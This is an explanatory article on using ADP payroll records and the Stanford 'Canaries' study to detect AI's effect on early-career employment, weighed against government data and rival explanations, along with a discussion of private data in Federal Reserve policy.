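# Payroll data as an early warning of AI's effect on jobs

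## How does payroll data give an early warning that official statistics miss?

Payroll data are the records employers keep to pay their staff. They show who works for an employer, in what job and at what salary. Many American employers leave this work to an outside company. The largest is ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers, roughly one in six in the country, as Fortune (2026) reported. Each pay period adds new records. Economists call these records administrative data, meaning data kept to run something rather than collected by a survey.

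In August 2025 three economists at Stanford University published a study of ADP's records that looked for early effects of generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, on jobs. Total employment looked healthy, but employment among early-career workers, those aged 22 to 25, was falling in the occupations whose tasks AI could most readily do or speed up, while growing in other occupations. The economists have revised the study twice, and the current version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows employment to June 2026. Its title refers to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of dangerous gas. The economists present their findings as a description, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

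### What the official figures leave out

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its monthly jobs report on two surveys. In one, the Current Employment Statistics survey (CES), employers report how many people are on their payrolls, but not those people's ages or occupations. If firms employed fewer young programmers, the CES would show only a slightly smaller total for their industries. If the same firms replaced them with an equal number of older programmers, the CES would show no change.

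The Current Population Survey (CPS), which goes to households, records age and occupation, but its sample is too small to track young workers in a single occupation from month to month. About 60,000 households a month are enough for a national unemployment rate, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in the survey in any given month, and 30 to 63 customer service representatives of that age. With 35 respondents, chance alone moves the count by about six in either direction (the square root of 35), or about 17%, while a real fall of 20% would remove seven. Monthly swings of 20% or more are common in these small groups, so a real fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Pooling a year of interviews would steady the figures, but the survey would lose the speed that made it attractive.

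Two bigger official sources are large enough but lack speed or detail. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) uses employers' tax filings to count nearly every job in the country, but it comes out five to six months after the quarter ends and doesn't include workers' age or occupation. The American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly survey of households, includes both, but in August 2026 its newest data were for 2024.

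| Source | Coverage | Delay | Age and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | About 60,000 households, monthly | A few weeks | Both, but very few people in each group |
| CES | A sample of employers, monthly | A few weeks | Neither |
| QCEW | Nearly all jobs, quarterly | Five to six months | Neither |
| ACS | A large sample of households, yearly | 2024 still the newest wave in August 2026 | Both |
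| ADP records in the Canaries paper | 3.5 to 5 million employees, monthly | Three to six weeks | Both |

The last row uses data for June 2026. The revised paper of 12 August included them, but ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, had already reported the main June readings in *Canaries Dashboard* by 22 July. That is no faster than the government's own jobs report. The payroll records are useful because they combine speed with large numbers of workers and details of their age and occupation.

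Online job advertisements and professional profiles are also fast and detailed, and several researchers have used them to study the same question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer payroll data, which record people who were paid, partly because AI may distort the alternatives. For example, when AI can write the advertisements, employers may post more jobs that they have little intention of filling.

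### How the indicator works

The Canaries panel includes only firms with earnings records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only their full-time workers under 70. It uses a fixed set of firms because ADP's client list changes constantly, and when a client leaves, its whole workforce vanishes from the records as if the firm had closed. In a sample that lets firms come and go, employment fell 3.7% between November 2022 and June 2026, while official payroll employment rose 3.1%. The fixed panel overstates growth instead, with employment rising 6.3% over the same period, probably because a firm has to survive for five and a half years to be included.

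ADP's researchers have matched more than 7,000 standardized job titles, such as "Search engine optimization specialist", to the government's list of occupations. About 30% of the records have no job title. Where possible, the study fills in the same worker's title from an earlier or later month, and it drops workers whose titles are still missing. The measured decline is larger with the titles filled in. Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations is at 88% of its November 2022 level with this step and 92% without it.

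Each occupation then gets a score for AI exposure. The main scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4, with human checks, to rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do that. The score describes what AI could do in a job, so a developer whose employer has never bought an AI tool still counts as highly exposed.

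Occupations are ranked by exposure score and divided into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while dishwashers and plumbers are in the least exposed. The groups contain very different numbers of workers because the division counts each occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. In the sample behind the public dashboard, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found 38.3% of workers in the most exposed group and 6.4% in the least exposed.

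Finally, the researchers split each group into six age bands, count the employees in each band every month, and divide each count by that band's count for November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Every line on the chart therefore equals 1 in that month, and a value of 0.89 means that employment has fallen 11% since.

The Canaries panel is different from ADP's better-known National Employment Report, which estimates how many jobs the whole US private sector added or lost. ADP builds that report from the weekly payroll records of more than 26 million employees and publishes it within days of the month's end (ADP, 2025). The October 2026 figure, a gain of 86,000 jobs, came out on 4 November (Kazin, 2026). Employers who use ADP tend to grow faster than others, so ADP Research, the company's economics arm, adjusts the estimate to the QCEW. The Canaries panel has no such correction, so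 it describes only its own firms, which may not represent the country.

### Working out the 19%

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of early-career workers in the two most exposed groups fell about 11%, to 0.89 of its starting level. In the three less exposed groups, employment of people the same age grew about 10%, to 1.10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask how far the exposed workers stand below where they would be had their employment grown like that of the others:

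1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

For every 100 AI-exposed early-career jobs in November 2022, there are now 89. If these jobs had kept pace with the comparison group, there would be 110. The shortfall is 21 jobs, or 19% of 110.

Only 11 of those 21 jobs ever existed. The other ten would have been added if employment in these occupations had grown as it did elsewhere, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of their young workers lost their jobs. The shortfall also depends on the comparison group, so a boom in warehouses and hospitals would raise it even if nothing changed for programmers. Older workers offer a partial check because the same occupations employ them too. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, much as it did in less exposed work.

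### Why the totals hide it

Early-career workers made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and in the paper's panel about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Multiplying these shares by the 11% fall gives its effect on total employment:

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.005

That is about half of one percent over 43 months. In a sample of 4.6 million workers, it comes to about 21,000 jobs, or 500 a month, which no one would notice by watching total employment in the panel, since that rose by about 6% over the same period.

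The divergence appears only when employment is broken down by age and exposure together. By age alone, early-career employment fell 1.9%, because growth in other jobs added about four percentage points and offset most of the roughly six points lost in exposed jobs. That looks like just a weak job market for young people. By exposure alone, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%, a little slower than the average. The CPS is the only monthly official survey that allows the combined breakdown, and its sample includes only a few dozen people in an occupation like software development.

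### The six facts

The payroll data show no widespread loss of jobs to AI across the economy. The 19% shortfall is in early-career employment in exposed occupations, and experienced workers show nothing comparable. The shortfall has widened from 15% in the data for July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It comes from reduced hiring, not more departures. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employers have adjusted the number of jobs, with little change in base pay.

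Payroll data can measure hiring because it tracks each worker from month to month. A worker who is on a firm's payroll one month but wasn't the month before counts as a hire, and one who drops off the payroll counts as a separation. Since 2022, young workers have left their jobs less often at every level of exposure to AI, and the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But a gap opened between their hiring rates. Firms were hiring fewer junior workers rather than dismissing unusual numbers of them, which calls for different policies than a wave of layoffs would.

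The paper's finding on automation uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the AI model Claude by task and by whether the user hands the task over or works through it with the model. Employment grew more slowly in occupations where users handed over tasks more often. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for early-career workers and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with no clear difference past 40. Collaborative use showed no such decline among young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for those aged 41 to 49. The paper presents this as its most direct evidence about mechanism. A general slump in office work would not predict such a specific pattern, but the result is still a correlation across occupations.

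The finding on pay is weaker than it seems because ADP's base salary figure leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and equity. These are largest in the well-paid jobs that score high on AI exposure, and employers could have cut them without the cuts appearing in ADP's figure.

### Three headlines, one series

Press coverage of the study has carried three different numbers. The first version reported a 13% relative decline, with data to July 2025. In November, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised this to 16%, with data to September. The current figure is 19%. These three figures can't be read as a trend because the first two were calculated differently. They were regression estimates that compared exposure groups inside the same firm at the same time, which removed the effect of anything that hits every group alike, such as a company-wide hiring freeze.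 The series calculated the same way throughout runs from 15% to 19%.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they switched from the regression to a simple ratio because the ratio requires no modeling choices. The regression estimates had also become less stable. When they reran the August 2025 regression on the new data, after improving how they match occupations, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank to about 5% and lost statistical significance, while the estimate for the next fifth held up at about 12%. A looser rule for which firms to include gave roughly 7% and 11%, both significant. The plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), acknowledges this sensitivity. The change seems reasonable for an indicator that has to come out every month, since anyone can check a ratio of two counts, though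 the ratio no longer filters out trouble at particular firms.

### From a paper to a monthly reading

On 10 June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, and ADP Research launched the Canaries Dashboard, a public tracker that repeats the paper's main calculations every month. In the announcement, Brynjolfsson argued that society is "flying blind" into a period of great consequence and cannot rely on anecdotes or on indicators that lag behind events (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

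Payroll data give a fast warning only if someone checks them on a schedule. In the dashboard's data, employment of early-career workers in highly exposed jobs has been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2023, but the first version of the paper didn't come out until August 2025. The pattern was building in ADP's records for 22 months before anyone published it, although ADP Research had reported part of it, that the country employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years before.

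Repeating the analysis also shows whether a gap is opening or closing, which a single paper cannot do. That helps to test the rival explanations, because a gap caused by pandemic hiring or high interest rates should fade. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune after the launch.

The dashboard's method differs slightly from the paper's. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the sample at launch covered 25,000 firms that had used ADP throughout the five years ending in April 2026, with workers in more than 730 occupations. The five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly and past values can change too. Late in 2027 the window will no longer include the base month, November 2022, and the Lab will have to lengthen the window or choose another base month.

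Richardson's next *Canaries Dashboard* post reported that in July 2026, early-career employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. In the least exposed jobs, early-career employment was flat. Across all ages, employment rose 0.1% in highly exposed jobs and 1.1% in the least exposed. The 3% early-career fall was smaller than June's 4.3%, but because employment in the least exposed jobs was flat, it still added to the kept-pace shortfall. That shortfall measures how far exposed early-career employment has fallen behind since 2022.

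Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment fell 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and grew 1.8% in the least exposed, a wider gap over the year than among those aged 22 to 25. AI may be starting to affect people later in their careers, or the gap may be a delayed result of missed hiring in 2023. Most people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now in the older group, and those who weren't hired in 2023 would be missing from its employment figures even if nothing new had happened to workers in their late twenties. Missed hiring in 2023 could not explain a similar gap if one later opened among people in their late thirties, because they had already started their careers by 2022.

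## Do government data confirm the warning?

The Canaries panel covers only firms that stayed with ADP for five and a half years. AI-exposed jobs for early-career workers could be shrinking at those firms while young people find the same work elsewhere. Government data can test that possibility, but they are less able to show whether AI is the cause, because high interest rates might still explain the divergence even if a survey reproduced it.

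### The same comparison in a national survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the yearly American Community Survey (ACS). They sorted its workers aged 22 to 25 into the same five exposure groups and compared employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most and least exposed. In ADP's records, growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed group. In the ACS, it was 2.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. That interval excludes anything near ADP's figure. It also includes zero, so the survey alone would not establish any divergence between the groups.

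The table gives the gap in percentage points for full-time employees, the closest match to ADP's sample.

| Sector | ADP | ACS | ACS, every respondent counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −24.4 |
| Goods-producing | −3.7 | +5.7 | +5.6 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −9.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +11.2 |
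| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 | −4.2 |

ADP's records and the ACS match closely in professional, information and financial services, where AI exposure is most common. They differ most in education, health and public administration, mainly in the least exposed jobs, such as cleaning and hands-on care. Early-career employment in those jobs grew 15% in ADP's records and fell 12% in the ACS. Young office workers are also overrepresented in ADP's panel, but that matters less. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by the national mix of young workers instead of the panel's lowers the average gap only from about 12.6 points to 10.9.

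Part of the disagreement may come from how the ACS weights its respondents. Each respondent represents many people, and the Census Bureau sets the weights so that the survey's totals match its population estimates. For 2024 the Bureau changed how it estimates net international migration, which altered the weights substantially. It advised users to compare percentages and averages across years rather than totals, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues need totals because they measure growth in the number of workers. The average weight fell more for young workers in the least exposed jobs than for those in the most exposed, which makes growth in the least exposed jobs look weaker and narrows the gap between the two groups.

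Counting every respondent equally avoids the problem and narrows the gap between the ACS and ADP by about a fifth. But it also removes the corrections for groups that answer surveys less often, so it is a check on the weights rather than a better estimate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of the divergence is consistent with national data but that its size appears specific to the ADP sample. They are particularly concerned that young workers may have moved to firms outside the panel, which has few very small businesses and no new ones. The comparison stops in 2024, so it does not cover the later growth in ADP's gap, which had reached 20.5 points by mid-2026.

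### What employers' records show about hiring

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators provide better support. The Census Bureau compiles them from administrative records that match workers to their employers. They include workers' ages and industries but not their occupations, so Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24 in each.

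In the most exposed fifth of industries, early-career employment fell by a statistically adjusted 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. As in ADP's records, the main cause was a drop in hiring, which began immediately. Tucker found the pattern in most sectors. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the rate is hires divided by the workforce, which had shrunk.

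Tucker's ten quarters end in mid-2025, when the Canaries panel showed employment 15% short of keeping pace. Tucker's 12% is a different measure, and it relies on an industry ranking, which groups a software company's programmers with its receptionists. Even so, government records, which don't depend on who buys ADP's services, show a sizable decline.

### People who never appear on a payroll

Payroll records don't include people who are never hired. A 23-year-old programmer who isn't hired might be unemployed, in graduate school or working in a café, and the employer's records would look the same in each case.

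Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, followed graduates instead of jobs. They scored each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its recent graduates had entered before ChatGPT, so later changes in the job market could not affect the score. They then used Census data to compare graduates' employment and earnings by major. The paper's September version found that among new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026) reported in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* that some were ending up in retail and food service.

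The fall in earnings is compatible with the steady base pay in ADP's records. When a graduate takes a job in a shop instead of an office, their earnings fall even if neither employer has changed its pay.

Unemployment figures are less worrying. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared that summer with the previous four. They found no jump, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment excludes people who want a job but haven't looked recently. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was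 still no significant increase in 2026.

These results can all be true. A graduate who wanted a programming job but took one in a restaurant counts as employed in the CPS, while ADP's records show one fewer young worker in exposed occupations. Fairlie and Wu also test for a change that is new in 2026. If graduates' prospects worsened in 2023 and stayed worse, most of the comparison summers would already include the decline.

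SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Unemployment also rose among young workers without degrees, which the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes as a sign that AI is probably not the driver. That inference is weakened by the fact that some work exposed to AI, such as customer service, often requires no degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few graduates, early-career employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

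The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as Axios (2025) reported in *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI*. A shortfall among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI doesn't contradict that finding, because it is too small a share of total employment.

### Interest rates

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI, because the occupations that score high on exposure also tend to be office jobs that require degrees and allow remote work, in industries that hired heavily during the pandemic.

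In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame the decline in young workers' employment on the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but their argument about timing is serious. Online job postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting developers build on ChatGPT's technology that March, and it did not launch a corporate version of ChatGPT until August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

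Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor lay off anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues move into it. Steady employment among experienced workers therefore doesn't prove that firms are still hiring them. In the job postings, openings for junior and senior workers fell roughly in parallel.

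But this argument doesn't explain 2026 well. People who were 22 when firms didn't hire them in 2022 are now over 25, so a freeze in that year alone would no longer reduce the early-career group. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which means hiring must have stayed weak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but their estimate only changed from −17.9 points to −17.8. That test is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity measure comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Tucker provides a more useful estimate, that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025, so interest rates probably contributed, but most of the decline needs another explanation.

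A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic is a related possible explanation. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the study of college majors strengthens the case for AI but doesn't rule out the slump. The slump can't fully explain the result in ADP's data, because excluding computer occupations leaves the estimate essentially unchanged and excluding technology firms reduces it only slightly.

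### Remote work

Junior hiring may have fallen because firms avoid hiring beginners into remote jobs, where they are harder to train. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that he favors this explanation, partly because the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). The New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be remote, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

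Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler reached a similar result with online professional profiles and job postings. Once they accounted for remote work, much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and found that accounting for remote work made the link stronger. Without that adjustment, an increase of one standard deviation in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.06 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. The adjustment increased the fall to 1.52 points, and remote work itself had a slightly positive association with the junior share.

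The disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by role, whereas the ADP version uses age. The ADP estimates also aren't very steady. The same calculation shows a difference of 0.59 points between 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

Early-career employment also grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, for example, have relatively high exposure but mostly work on site. Remote work can't directly explain the slower growth in these jobs, but it could still explain part of the decline elsewhere. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

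### A decline that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, the sharpest deterioration should follow ChatGPT's release. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before the release, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging in their own data.

During the pandemic, early-career employment in the most exposed jobs rose relative to the least exposed, reaching about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline had reversed the rise by about November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. A simple return to normal should have stopped at the old level, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

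This rules out a temporary pandemic boom as the full explanation. It doesn't show that AI became the cause in November 2022, because the line was already falling when it crossed the old level. Tucker's hiring data show a sharper break. Hiring of early-career workers to fill new and vacated jobs fell suddenly when ChatGPT appeared, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. But an immediate drop is also hard to explain by AI, because so few firms had adopted it. The timing would make more sense if employers held off hiring because they expected AI to change the work, but neither dataset records why an employer left a post empty.

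### Education

Adjusting for education weakens the estimate the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs halves, from about −18 points to −9, and is only marginally significant. In the panel that begins in 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from −19 points to −6, and it is no longer statistically significant.

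The smaller number, adjusted for education, is the better one if something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because AI is good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. Adjusting for education would then remove some of the effect it was supposed to isolate. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few comparable jobs.

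The evidence is mixed when occupations are grouped by education level. In occupations that mostly employ graduates, early-career employment fell overall and differed only slightly by AI exposure. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, since programmers and other exposed professionals are central to that case. In occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, a divergence visible up to age 30. Poor schooling among graduates cannot explain this divergence.

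### Comparisons within firms and between places

The paper's comparisons within firms add little support for AI as the cause. Updating and cleaning the data more than halved the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, which is now smaller than the decline in the next fifth. If AI exposure were driving the result, the decline should not be smaller in the most exposed jobs.

A more direct test would compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. ADP's data don't allow this because the firms are anonymous. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had records detailed enough to make this comparison. They found that early-career employment had declined but that AI adoption was not driving the decline, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that such studies also have problems, because firms that adopt AI differ from others and employers may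 change their hiring before they adopt it.

Their closest substitute compares American states by how heavily residents use Claude. Early-career employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in those with the lightest. This fits an AI effect, although heavy-use states may also have more technology firms and remote workers.

The evidence is consistent with AI having reduced early-career hiring, but it does not establish how much of the decline AI caused. The strongest evidence that AI contributed is that employment fell most where people use AI to automate tasks, and that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. Education and the earlier decline are the main reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole drop in hiring.

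### Has a wider change followed?

Trouble among early-career workers is an early warning only if it comes before a wider change, such as falling employment among experienced workers or across occupations exposed to AI. Otherwise, it is still a problem for young workers, but it doesn't help predict what will happen to anyone else.

ADP's data did provide an early view of young workers. The first Canaries paper appeared in August 2025, and Tucker's confirmation from government records followed in 2026. The payroll data showed what was happening earlier than other statistics did, but they did not predict it.

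There are some signs that slower employment growth in exposed jobs is spreading to slightly older workers. In the panel that begins in 2021, employment growth among those aged 26 to 30 was 7.4 points lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, compared with 19.3 points for those aged 22 to 25. As in the dashboard's data, hires that were not made earlier probably account for part of this gap.

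That explanation doesn't fit workers aged 31 to 34, who were at least 27 when ChatGPT appeared. Their employment growth was 5.8 points lower in the second most exposed group of occupations. But the most exposed group shows no clear decline for workers that age, and neither result is statistically significant in the panel of firms going back to 2018. Neither panel shows a clear decline in the most exposed jobs for workers 35 and older.

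Slower hiring across the economy could also be the wider change. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* in November that AI's effects may be appearing this way rather than in higher unemployment. In ADP's records, however, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and every level of AI exposure. The slowdown is hard to attribute to AI because it includes workers with little exposure, such as dishwashers and plumbers. Total employment in the panel was still higher in June 2026 than when ChatGPT was released, even in the most exposed occupations.

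## Can a private company's records do the work of a public statistic?

The Canaries Dashboard can continue only while ADP supplies the records behind it. The US Federal Reserve also relied on ADP's weekly payroll data for years to fill gaps in the official statistics, until the company stopped sharing the data in 2025.

### Why the Fed wanted payroll records

Fewer employers now take part in the survey behind the official jobs report. Brynjolfsson's *How representative is ADP employment data?* reports that 43% of selected employers agreed to supply data in 2024, down from about 58% before 2020. Those that take part also reply more slowly. In *Let's Get on With It*, Fed governor Christopher Waller (2025) noted that about 60% now reply in time for the first estimate, compared with 75% a decade ago, although about 95% still reply by the final one. The first estimate has therefore become more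 provisional.

In August 2025 the BLS cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 280,000 jobs, and President Trump fired the bureau's head. Over the first half of that year, revisions removed about 488,000 jobs from the official count, while ADP's revisions nearly cancelled out. After its revisions, the BLS showed only 14,000 more new jobs than ADP for the six months. This is impressive for ADP, but six months is a short test, and Brynjolfsson, who reports the result, helps produce ADP's estimate.

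A government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 suspended the official jobs report for 43 days, while ADP kept publishing.

Payroll records had already proved useful in March 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses within days. The official survey for that month covered the pay period that included 12 March, before most of the closures, and showed about 700,000 jobs lost. Fed economists had ADP's weekly records, and by mid-April Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tracking Labor Market Developments during the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the country had lost about 13 million paid jobs in two weeks of March. It had lost fewer than nine million in the whole Great Recession of 2007–2009. Official figures did not show a collapse on that scale until 8 May.

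The Fed had already cut interest rates by then, so the early reading had little effect on them. But Mary Daly, president of the Fed's regional bank in San Francisco, recalled in *Panel Discussion on the Value of Private-Sector Data* (2026) that the reading let the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, tell the public how bad the damage was.

### Testing private data outside a crisis

In March 2026 five economists presented *Private Canaries* at the US Monetary Policy Forum, a yearly conference in New York. The paper tests whether private records help to predict total employment and inflation. It isn't about AI or young workers, despite its title.

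Economists built an index from ADP's payroll data, retirement-account records from the investment company Vanguard, and checking-account data from the bank JPMorgan Chase. According to Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed*, forecasts that used both the index and official data were better than forecasts from official data alone at predicting the first BLS estimate of private job growth, the final revision two months later, and job growth six months ahead. Adding the index also helped to anticipate inflation. The economists left out the pandemic, so its swings don't account for the results. They think private data help most with small firms and lower-income workers, where government surveys may be weaker.

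The paper's case study is the summer of 2025. ADP's data had indicated a weakening job market since the spring, but the first official reports for May and June showed healthy gains, which later revisions erased. The Fed waited until September to cut interest rates. According to ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026), the paper suggests that private data might have justified an earlier cut of a quarter of a percentage point. Reuters reported a stronger finding, that the Fed would probably have cut sooner.

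An economist from each of the three companies that supplied the data co-wrote the paper. The program for Chicago Booth's *2026 US Monetary Policy Forum* (2026) lists Nela Richardson of ADP, Fiona Greig of Vanguard and Michael Feroli of JP Morgan alongside two university professors, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Anil Kashyap. The three companies benefit from a finding that their data are valuable. That matters more for the claim about interest rates, which is a judgment about what Fed officials would have done, than for the forecasts, which others can compare with the official figures.

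Daly disputed that judgment. She agreed that private data help policymakers, but officials in June 2025 were unsure about much more than jobs. Their forecasts for economic growth that year ranged from 1.1% to 2.1%, and they didn't know how far new tariffs would raise prices. An earlier sign of weak hiring would not have settled those questions. She also asked the economists to add cases in which private data would have misled the Fed, since an early warning is of little use if it signals several downturns that never happen, even if it catches every real one.

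In *Discussion Points on "Private Canaries"* (2026), Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson called private and public data complements rather than substitutes, and pointed out that the United States has had only 12 recessions since 1950. Economists need long records to learn which indicators change before a recession does. ADP's weekly records begin in July 2009, just after the Great Recession ended, and the main Canaries panel begins in January 2021.

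The success of the forecasts in *Private Canaries* doesn't by itself show that the Stanford study is reliable. The forecasts were of an official figure, total private employment, which the BLS publishes every month. No comparable monthly figure exists for early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations.

### The National Employment Report's record

ADP's National Employment Report and the official count of private jobs move closely together over the long run, with a correlation of 0.98. Daly pointed out that policymakers need the short-run changes, and these match less well. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* compares the monthly changes in private employment from 2022 to 2025 with estimates from ADP and from Revelio Labs, which counts workers from their online professional profiles.

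| Agreement with the BLS monthly change | ADP | Revelio |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Same direction (gain or loss) | 90% of months | 90% of months |
| Within 50% of the BLS figure | 65% | 46% |
| Within 25% | 46% | 23% |
| Within 10% | 17% | 4% |

The 90% for direction is limited evidence of accuracy, because employment grew in most of those months and a forecaster who always predicted a gain would also have scored well. In the second half of 2025, when job growth had nearly stopped and the direction was in doubt, ADP reported losses in three months for which the BLS reported gains. The largest miss came in October 2024, when ADP estimated a gain of 221,000 jobs and the BLS a loss of 1,000.

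These gaps partly reflect error in the BLS figure, which is also an estimate from a sample. In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) treated the official survey and an index they built from ADP's records as two imperfect readings of true job growth, which nobody observes directly. Their best estimate gave the two readings about equal weight. Averaging helps because errors from separate samples partly cancel. If the two errors are equally large and unrelated, the average's typical error is about 29% smaller than that of either reading alone (1 − 1/√2).

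ADP's numbers also depend on what it counts as a job. Cajner and colleagues found that about 18 million people had stopped receiving paychecks by 4 April 2020, but only about six million had disappeared from ADP's payroll systems. Most of the others were on unpaid leave. ADP's current method, introduced in 2022, relies mainly on the number of people in the payroll system, which is steadier in normal times. This probably explains why ADP's history now shows 6.1 million jobs lost in April 2020, while the official figure is 19.6 million. ADP had originally announced a loss of 20.2 million, as The Week reported in *U.S. loses 20.2 million private sector jobs in April, ADP says*.

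Choosing between private estimates is hardest when there is no official figure. For September 2025, ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs and Revelio a gain of 60,000. The shutdown had delayed the official report, so nobody could tell which was closer. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) adds that companies like these struggle to measure unemployment, because they can't easily observe people who neither have a job nor apply for one online.

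### Why ADP needs the government's count

ADP's clients differ from American employers as a whole in size, industry and location. Employers with fewer than 50 workers have 32.4% of the employees in ADP's records but 43.9% of those in the QCEW, the government's near-complete count of jobs. Manufacturers and firms in the Northeast are overrepresented. ADP corrects for this by grouping employers by industry, state and size, then giving each group the weight it has in the QCEW.

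Suppose that in some month employment falls 1% at employers with fewer than 50 workers and grows 1% at all the others. With ADP's own mix of clients, total growth would be

0.324 × (−1%) + 0.676 × 1% ≈ 0.35%

and with the national mix it would be

0.439 × (−1%) + 0.561 × 1% ≈ 0.12%

Across about 131 million private-sector jobs, that is the difference between a gain of 460,000 and a gain of 160,000.

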